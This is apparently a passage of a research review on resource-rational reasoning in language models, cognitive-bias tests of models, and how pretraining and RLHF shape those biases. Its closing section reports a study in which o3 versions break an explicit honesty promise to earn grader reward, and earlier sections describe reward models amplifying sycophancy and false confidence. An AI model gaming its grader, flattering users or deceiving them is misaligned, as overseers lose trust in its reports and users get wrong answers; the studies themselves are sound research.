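Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to three limits. People have little time, so they must learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity. People cannot copy what they know directly into another brain, so they need language and teaching.

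Machines can escape all three limits. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person speaking without pause would need over 5,000 years to say that much. Developers can also add processors and copy what one system has learned into another. Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to show how this changes the best way to solve a problem. Computer calculations have shown that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a huge table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, and use memorised sequences and intermediate goals such as finishing one side. Their method suits a brain, but a computer that holds the table doesn't need it.

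Griffiths adds that machines should resemble people when they face the same limits. His example is a space probe that must act on its own, with little power and a slow connection to Earth. Language models face different limits. A model's context length limits how much text it can take in at once, users do not want to wait long for an answer, and every token of a reasoning trace costs money. A model may therefore have good reason to stop thinking early.

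A language model need not stop reasoning where a person would, or take the same shortcuts, because bounded optimality is always relative to a particular machine. Lieder and Griffiths assume that people can count and recall memories but cannot apply Bayes's rule as a basic mental step. On that assumption, neglecting the base rate may save a person real effort, but a language model can write out Bayes's rule for a screening test in a line or two. Similarly, take-the-best saves a person from looking up more cues, but a model that already has all nine cues in its prompt saves almost nothing by ignoring eight of them.

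Framing is an even clearer case, because converting "90% survive" into "10% die" takes one subtraction. Zhang and colleagues told models to do this conversion, but the models still often changed their advice with the wording, which suggests that the amount of computation required was not the obstacle.

### Deciding how long a model should reason

Several groups now train models to weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the computation it requires, some with a formula much like Lieder and Griffiths's. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) scored each reasoning trace by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. They had a model write four traces for each question, then trained it on those that scored above average. Two small Llama models trained this way used 23%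 and 32% fewer tokens than versions trained only on traces that led to correct answers, and were at least as accurate.

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, leave the model itself unchanged and train a small add-on that decides after each paragraph whether to stop. It maximises

accuracy − λ × number of tokens

where λ is the price of a token. With λ at 0.00002, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 2 percentage points. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right on each of two problems, and 1,000 more tokens would raise this to 65% on one and leave it unchanged on the other. It should continue only with the one that would improve. A rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence treats them alike, and Ehab and colleagues prove that such a rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their method shortened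 reasoning by 20 to 60% with little loss of accuracy.

Other methods give similar savings. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained a model to stop once its answer had stabilised. It used 40% fewer tokens on a set of mathematics problems, and its score fell by half a percentage point. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) let a model choose between no, short and long reasoning at the start of each response, which shortened the average response by 41%.

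*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes the excess reasoning as a failure of resource rationality. It seems to waste computation more than it reduces accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found that when a small model already had the right answer, continuing to reason lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. But an ideal stopping rule would have raised overall accuracy by at most 1.8 points for that model and 2.5 for a larger one.

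These studies also bear on the objection about arbitrary costs. A developer knows what a token costs and how long it takes to produce, so nobody has to infer either from the model's behaviour. Someone still has to decide how many tokens a correct answer is worth. People who stop thinking too soon usually bear some of the consequences themselves, but a model's provider may pay for the tokens while the user suffers from the mistake. A value of λ that suits the provider may therefore be far too high for a patient asking about surgery.

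Models are worse at dividing their effort among several problems. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with points for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. A resource-rational examinee would favour questions that offer many points for few tokens. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, and the effort they put into a question barely correlated with its points (0.00 to 0.11). On the longest exams, the five models the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions.

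*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested three frontier models as agents and found that having them explicitly decide which piece of work was worth doing next improved their results on all four benchmarks at the main budget settings. Models can therefore be given the ability to ration computation, but a model that reasons well does not automatically have it.

### Too little computing or too little data

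A lack of computing power and a lack of data are both reasons to use a heuristic, and people often lack both. The driver at the bridge lacks computing power, since the information is already in the driver's memory and more thinking would bring a better answer. The visitor who has seen only four July days lacks data, and no amount of calculation will reveal what the other days were like. The fixed guess of 18 degrees is better in that case because it is more accurate, not because it is faster.

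The argument that heuristics save computation weakens as computing becomes faster or cheaper. In the table above, making samples ten times faster raised the best number of samples from one to seven, and the same logic applies when a model's tokens fall in price. But heuristics also help when data is scarce, and cheaper computing does not change that. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) shows that simple heuristics, such as relying on a single cue or counting cues, make substantial progress in learning from only a few examples. They therefore remain useful to a machine of any size when few relevant examples exist.

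Griffiths notes that developers can often buy more data, and sometimes computing can produce it. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated games. This worked because the rules of Go are fully known, so a simulated game is as real as any other, whereas a simulated flu season contains only what its programmers assumed about flu. More computing can also help a model use scarce data better, for instance by finding the intermediate strength of prior that beat both take-the-best and regression in Parpart and colleagues' tests. A shortage of data therefore justifies relying on strong assumptions, but not necessarily the ones built into human heuristics.

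Interpreting a breast cancer screening test requires both calculation and data. Applying Bayes's rule takes a model only a few tokens, so limited computation doesn't justify answering 80% instead of 7.8%. But for a woman who has found a lump, the model needs the base rate for women like her, and more computation can't replace that figure if nobody has collected it.

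## Which human biases language models show

A language model may give the answers that a human mental shortcut would produce, even when the shortcut saves it no computation. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving models questions that psychologists wrote for people, or new questions with the same structure. They have found that models share some human biases, that newer models have lost others, and that models are sometimes biased in the opposite direction.

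### Measuring a bias

A single answer rarely reveals a bias. If a model estimates that a supplier will deliver 60% of its orders on time, the estimate alone doesn't show whether an unrelated number earlier in the prompt influenced it. Researchers therefore write two versions of each question. The treatment version includes one detail that should not affect the answer, such as the unrelated number, and the control version omits it. They ask the model each version several times and compare the average answers.

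Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns this comparison into a score:

bias score = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options on the answer scale, so n − 1 is the scale's range. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people show. Suppose a question has 11 options, and people's answers shift upwards when the prompt contains a high number. If the model's mean answer rises from 5 to 7, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. If it falls from 5 to 3, the score is −0.2.

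On a yes-or-no question, the score is the difference between two proportions. In Wang and Redelmeier's lung cancer case, GPT-4's gap of 63 percentage points gives a score of 0.63, while the physicians' score is 0.34. According to Petrova, the models also showed larger biases than practising doctors in many of the study's other comparisons.

A score of zero means only that the irrelevant detail made no difference, so a model that always answers 5 scores zero whatever the correct answer is. Averages over several questions can also be misleading, because scores of 0.3 and −0.3 cancel out. Kraishan therefore also reports the average size of the shifts regardless of direction, which is 0.3 in this example.

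### Three kinds of answer

A model with a score of −0.2 departs from the norm, but not in the way people do. Researchers need three categories to describe such cases: answers that conform to the norm, answers that match the usual human departure from it, and answers that do neither.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, sort answers into human-like, rational and other. One of their questions, taken from Kahneman and Tversky's work on prospect theory, has two scenarios. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, the person ends up with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first scenario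 and the gamble in the second, so Bini and colleagues classify that pair of answers as human-like. They classify taking the sure option both times as rational, and every other pair as other.

That puts a model that gambles both times in the wrong category, because someone who enjoys risk can gamble twice without violating any axiom of expected utility theory, which requires only that the two choices agree. The mistake did not affect the results for the four largest models in the study, because none of them gambled both times. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same pair of choices as humans typically do in all 100 runs, and Llama 3 70B took the sure option twice in all 100.

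Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also counted correct answers with sound reasoning as human-like. By their definition, a perfect reasoner would be entirely human-like, so their percentages and those of Bini and colleagues do not measure the same thing.

### Early results

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a set of classic experiments. GPT-3 made several human-like errors, but small changes to the problems could also make it fail badly. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Among the early models, larger ones gave the tempting answer more often. The models behind ChatGPT mostly avoided it, and *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) puts GPT-4's accuracy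 at over 90%.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found that the mistakes their seven models made were often unlike human mistakes. Some replies contained arithmetic errors, and others contained correct reasoning but gave a wrong answer.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues asked 12 models 16 questions, 100 times each. Six questions are about preferences, such as how to weigh a gain against a loss or whether to avoid a gamble with unknown odds. The other ten are about beliefs and include tests of base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and anchoring. The table shows how many questions each of the largest models answered the same way in a clear majority of runs.

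| Model | Human-like on preference questions (of 6) | Rational on belief questions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models gave fewer human-like answers to preference questions and fewer rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave rational answers to only two belief questions. Across the four companies, the newer large model was 27 percentage points more likely than the older one to give a human-like answer to a preference question, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer to a belief question. Large models differed from smaller ones of the same generation in similar ways, although the increase in human-like preferences was too uncertain to count as established.

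A forecasting task further supported the result on beliefs. The models saw a chart of a random series in which part of each value carries over to the next. People overestimate how much carries over, and so did three smaller models. Their larger counterparts showed almost none of this error when forecasting the next value, but they did make it when forecasting five steps ahead.

One reason for the contrast may be that belief questions have correct answers, which more capable models are more likely to find. Calculation can't determine whether a model should want to gamble. The model has no money at stake, so its answer probably depends on what its training made likely, and much of its training text describes what people want.

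Bini and colleagues tested models released between 2022 and 2024, so their results may not describe current ones. The answers also depended on instructions. Telling the models to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility made rational answers about 4 percentage points more common on preference questions and 3 points more common on belief questions. When the researchers added a summary of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers to three questions about prospect theory were 29 points less common than with the investor instruction alone. Perhaps the summary mainly led the models to reproduce the choices people make.

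### Forty-five models and a doubtful answer key

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios about eight biases, then filled each with 25 sets of names and numbers and phrased each version at five levels of detail, producing 27,500 prompts. They collected 2,887,500 responses from 45 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and classed each response as biased, unbiased or unrelated. On average, between 17.8% and 57.3% of responses matched the bias. Larger models tended to do better. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances) by up to 8.8%.

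The rate of biased answers differs greatly by bias, even within one model. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the biased answer to about 1% of the prompts on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, and to 51% of those on overattribution.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the design has no control version. A model that chose at random between a biased and an unbiased answer would appear biased half the time. Some of Knipper and colleagues' examples also have questionable answers. In one, a person meets an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. The researchers count it as bias to guess that the person in dress trousers is the therapist, because either could be. But electricians wear overalls far more often than therapists do, so by Bayes's rule that guess is the right one. In another, they count it as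 bias to take 100 coins for certain over a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50, which is worth 150 on average. But expected utility theory allows that choice for anyone who dislikes risk.

The two examples illustrate representativeness and prospect theory, the biases that Knipper and colleagues single out for high error rates across models, so some of those errors may be reasonable answers. Their framing example is better because anyone who prefers a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% mortality rate has chosen the worse record.

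### Doing nothing and saying no

People often judge causing harm by acting to be worse than allowing equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, although some moral theories would defend the judgment. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a range of models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In the other nine, which set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people.

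A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no", a habit that people do not have. Suppose one user asks whether to report a colleague and another asks whether to keep quiet about the same colleague. A model that only prefers inaction answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so both users stay silent, whereas a model that only prefers the word "no" answers "no" to both and so gives them opposite advice. Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and compared the models with 491 people. Omission bias in these models exaggerates a human pattern, while the bias towards "no" belongs in the third category.

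*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for such reversals in 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. Doing nothing leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and ends its suffering in the second, so a model with a settled view about the deer should intervene in exactly one version.

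| Model | Does nothing in both | Intervenes in both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o intervened in both versions more often than they did nothing in both, so a test for omission bias alone would make them seem more consistent than they are. Lee and colleagues compared two model sizes in three families, and in each family the larger model had less omission bias. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49.1% in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one.

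These rates are higher than a random set of dilemmas would produce, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a panel of five simulated philosophers took opposite sides. Five of the newer and larger models did nothing in both versions 16.6% of the time on average on the selected scenarios, compared with 7.5% on a random sample from the full pool. In Lee and colleagues' design, doing nothing also always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that simply tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. The wording experiments of Cheung and colleagues avoid this problem.

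### Whether longer reasoning helps

According to dual-process theories, many human biases come from fast intuition, and deliberation corrects some of them. If a reasoning trace works like deliberation, models should become less biased as they reason for longer. Kraishan tested this prediction with 30 short decision problems, five for each of six biases. The problems came from a set of 30,000 tests for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025).

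Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each reasoning model had a counterpart that answered without a reasoning phase, which for GPT-5.1 was the same model with reasoning turned off. Kraishan limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens where the model allowed it. Every model answered the control and treatment versions ten times at each setting.

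The token limits did not work as intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within them but used only 437 to 620 tokens on average at the three higher settings. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at each of those settings. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

Reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their shifts were larger by 0.031 on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). Reasoning may therefore have had no effect or made bias slightly worse, but it is unlikely to have reduced bias substantially on these problems. No model's shifts reliably shrank as it used more tokens.

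The direction of the shifts was more surprising:

| Bias | Mean score | Models leaning in the human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.035 | 1 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment (continuing a failing project because of past investment) | −0.070 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | 0 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.336 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain) | −0.586 | 0 of 7 |

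Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. On an 11-point scale, an irrelevant number moved the average answer by about 1.6 points. Framing moved it by more than 3 points, but in the opposite direction from people's answers. An auditor who checked only for human-like framing effects would miss how heavily the models' answers depended on wording.

Each row of the table is based on just five problems. Asking a model the same question many times shows precisely how it answers that question, but not how it answers others of the same kind. When Kraishan treated the five problems as five observations, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. The average for loss aversion could lie anywhere from −0.914 to 0.031, because the five problems gave very different results.

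The loss aversion score is also hard to interpret. Kraishan suggests that a reasoner who simply chose the highest average payoff would get a negative score on these problems. If so, the treatment version changes something that should affect the answer, so a rational model would not score zero, and a large negative score would be a sign of good reasoning. Anchoring does not have this problem, because the number in the prompt should have no influence on the answer.

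Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five problems, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the anchoring effect. Five problems are also too few to rule out chance. Reasoning traces averaged at most about 3,400 tokens, so the study does not show what much longer reasoning would do.

In the moral dilemmas of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, some reasoning did help. When they told eight models to think step by step, the rate of doing nothing in both versions fell from 30.0% to 14.0%. The rate of intervening in both rose from 6.2% to 14.3%, which offset part of the gain, but consistent answers still increased from 63.7% to 71.7%. Other kinds of reasoning made matters worse. Asking the models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of doing nothing in both versions to 40.4%. Asking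 them to imagine the reverse situation raised it to 56.7%, even though that instruction draws attention to the inconsistency. The content of a reasoning trace may therefore matter more than its length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer early then uses its reasoning to defend inaction, whereas one that begins with a moral principle can apply it to both versions.

### Newer models

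*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) studies some of the newest models as agents with a search tool. It reports confirmation bias as a difference in percentage points between paired conditions.

| Model | Confirmation effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 |
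| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 |

The two small negative figures could be due to chance. Anthropic's newer models showed no detectable effect, while OpenAI's showed a very large one, so newer models are not always free of this bias. Kraishan's study also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, whose confirmation score there was negative. The two studies used different tasks, and the same model can evidently score in opposite directions on tasks that share a label such as "confirmation bias".

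Results on framing conflict similarly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models often moved from "uncertain" to "no" when a prompt stated the chance of failure. This is the direction one would expect from people and the opposite of what Kraishan found. However, Zhang and colleagues asked about a single course of action, and people may react differently to such wording than to a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

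Anchoring has been more consistent. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found it in Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They described a shoplifting case, mentioned the sum of two dice, and asked for a sentence of three to nine months. When the sum rose from 3 to 9, Jev's average sentence rose from 6.25 to 6.55 months. They modelled the test on an experiment with legal professionals, whose average rose from 5.28 to 7.81 months. Jev's shift was about an eighth as large.

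### Familiar questions and small changes

Many psychology books and web pages discuss the Linda problem, usually with the popular answer, the correct answer and an explanation. A model trained on those pages could answer correctly from memory without being able to apply the conjunction rule. It could also repeat the popular answer because the pages describe it as the one most people give. Researchers call this contamination, and it affects any test that uses famous questions.

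Training on published discussions of these questions might account for part of the contrast between preferences and beliefs. Texts about belief questions usually explain the right answer, while texts about preference questions often just report what most people chose. All 16 questions that Bini and colleagues took from psychology have published originals. Their forecasting task is less exposed to this problem because they generated the random series themselves, and the larger models had more accurate beliefs there too.

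Imperatrice and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by giving Jev both an original problem and an edited version with the same logic. Both versions of the conjunction problem asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose the correct answer in all 500 responses to the original and the wrong answer in all 500 responses to the edited version. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%.

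They then wrote 30 more conjunction problems, and Jev got 54% of its responses wrong. It was always right on 11 of them and always wrong on nine. On two, its accuracy was 0% or 100%, depending on which answer was listed first. This pattern is what one would expect if Jev had memorised the original problem, but it does not prove that Jev had, as Imperatrice and colleagues acknowledge. The new problems differed in plausibility, grammar and language, and any of these could have caused errors. Jev also solved three edited problems of the bat-and-ball type, with 500 correct responses to each, so new wording does not always make it fail.

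Editing a problem can also reverse the direction of a bias. Jev almost always chose the safe option in a framing problem, whichever wording it saw. But in the original version, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave the risky option by 34 points, as expected from a person. In the edited version, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points. A researcher who tested only one version would have missed the reversal.

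The labels and order of options can affect a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that three older models chose the first option on a list in 77 to 79% of opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. If people also prefer the first option, this tendency looks like a human bias. A control version removes the problem only if it lists the options in the same order as the treatment version.

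Asking a model the same question many times does not make up for testing it on a narrow set of questions. In Bini and colleagues' study, a large model gave the same kind of answer in all 100 runs on most questions. People differ more in their answers, even on the Linda problem, which 15% of the students answered correctly. A hundred runs of one prompt are therefore closer to one participant answering a hundred times than to a hundred participants. To show that a model has a human bias, researchers need to test it on many unfamiliar problems about that bias, with the answer options in more than one order.

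## How human patterns enter a model in training, and how they are lost

Tests of a finished model show which human biases it has, but not which stage of training produced them. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) name three sources of these biases in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*: the text a model learns from, the design of the network, and the people who rate its answers. Later training can also remove human patterns, especially when it rewards correct answers. To separate these effects, researchers compare a model before and after a stage of training, or give two models each other's training data.

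### Predicting what people write

During pretraining, a base model learns to predict text and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual continuation. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Suppose the text contains many replies to the bat-and-ball problem, and half of them give the wrong answer of 10 cents, as about half of the Princeton students did. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has an average penalty of 2.31, because its penalty on the wrong replies is so large. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for repeating a mistake as often as people make it.

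How often people make a given reasoning error depends on where they are writing. Textbook solutions are more often right than forum replies, and a model that predicts text well learns this difference. The same base model may therefore give the popular wrong answer after one prompt and the correct answer after another.

A network's design can produce similar patterns even if the model doesn't learn them from people. Most language models process each word using only the text up to that point. Song and colleagues cite research in which this restriction made models prone to order effects regardless of the text they were trained on.

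### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether a model's biases come from the base model or from the instruction data, the example responses that developers use in post-training. They studied two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets that developers had used to tune them. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single question and answer.

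Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model separately on each set of instruction data, a method they call cross-tuning. They did this three times for each combination, with different random settings, to produce 12 models. They measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its answers to treatment and control prompts. If biases come from the instruction data, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores across the biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, the similarity should be among models with the same base.

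They compared the two groupings using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model resembles its own group more than the other.

| Models grouped by | Using one score per bias | Using a score for every scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model matters more than the instruction data, including in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. But all of these scores are close to zero, so the groups overlap a lot. The average distance between two profiles was 1.18 when they shared a base model and 1.33 when they didn't, a difference of only about 12%.

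Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion, shows how the two stages interact. On valid arguments, the developers' own tuning raised T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most models based on T5 still had positive scores and most based on OLMo had negative ones, so the base model largely determined which way tuning pushed the bias. Neither base model showed much of this bias before tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that it was already present but hidden, but a base model that barely followed the question would also score near zero.

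T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the architecture. The experiment didn't include training on human ratings or on rewards for correct answers either.

### How ratings amplify a preference

To make use of raters' choices between pairs of answers, developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, to predict those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

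P(raters prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A. Suppose A is a confident wrong answer, B is a hedged correct answer, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a reward model that fits these ratings perfectly will score A higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Next, developers train the language model to give answers with high scores. With no other constraint, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine the standard version, in which training maximises

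average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed, and β is the weight of the penalty. For two answers, the exact solution is

new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(gap/β)

A gap of ln 1.5 multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 if β is 1, and by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, if β is 0.1. The table shows how often the model would then give the confident wrong answer.

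| Before this training | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

The model reproduces the raters' 60% only if the penalty weight is 1 and the two answers start out equally likely. With a weight of 0.1, one of the values that Xiao and colleagues tested, a modest preference among raters leads the model to give the preferred answer almost every time. Real training only approximates this solution, because developers have a limited number of ratings and often stop training early.

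Amplification pushes the model toward the answer most raters prefer, so it can also remove errors when the majority is right. Suppose a model starts with equal odds of giving the right and wrong answers to the Linda problem, and is trained with a penalty weight of 0.1. If raters preferred the wrong answer 36% of the time, like the graduate students with training in statistics, the model would give it only 0.3% of the time. If they preferred it 85% of the time, like the undergraduates who chose between the two statements, the model would give it practically always.

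Xiao and colleagues treat the loss of minority views as a defect and replace the penalty with one that preserves the raters' proportions. That makes sense for questions of taste, such as whether to suggest tea or coffee, but if 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer to a question of fact, the model would give that answer 60% of the time.

### Do raters really prefer confidence?

The figure of 60% is invented, but reward models do tend to penalise expressions of doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. When two answers were equally wrong, all five models scored the direct one above the one that began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to right answers reduced the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average.

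Human raters seem to be at least partly responsible for language models' tendency to express certainty more often than doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the answers that human judges had chosen and rejected. The judges were biased against expressions of doubt, but they did not favour expressions of certainty, and chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones. A reward model's scores followed the same order, averaging 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Models trained on human ratings used more words of certainty than of doubt, while base models did the opposite.

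But a reward model can also learn a preference that its raters do not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer correlated at 0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with those of people. Developers who find such features in a finished model's answers may therefore be wrong to blame human psychology.

A preference for agreement works like a preference for confidence. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest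 score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This matches their proof that optimisation increases an unwanted behaviour only if the reward already favours it.

They suggest that raters may prefer agreement because they find it supportive or share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs are an important cause, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

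Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to stop biased ratings from reaching the reward model. Another language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a rating, and the rating's weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the point at which the weight falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a rating with a D of 0.2 has a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 has a weight of 0.05. In their tests, three of every four ratings favoured the biased answer. Models trained with the weights chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without them, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

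They simulated the ratings by labelling biased answers as preferred, so the result does not show how well the method works with real raters. The method also depends on a judge that can detect the biases. One of their judges, a small Mistral model, consistently gave reversed verdicts on some biases. They identified these biases using 20 labelled examples of each bias, then flipped the judge's verdicts on them.

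### Learning what the grader wants

In these examples, the model learns to give a certain kind of answer. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. Such a model could write a confident answer because it predicts that confidence will score well, even if it internally represents the matter as uncertain. A test of its answers would show overconfidence, although its estimate of its own chances of being right might be quite accurate.

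*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in OpenAI's o3. The researchers used versions from different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Ordinary tests can't detect the strategy when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because the two motives then lead to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

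| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

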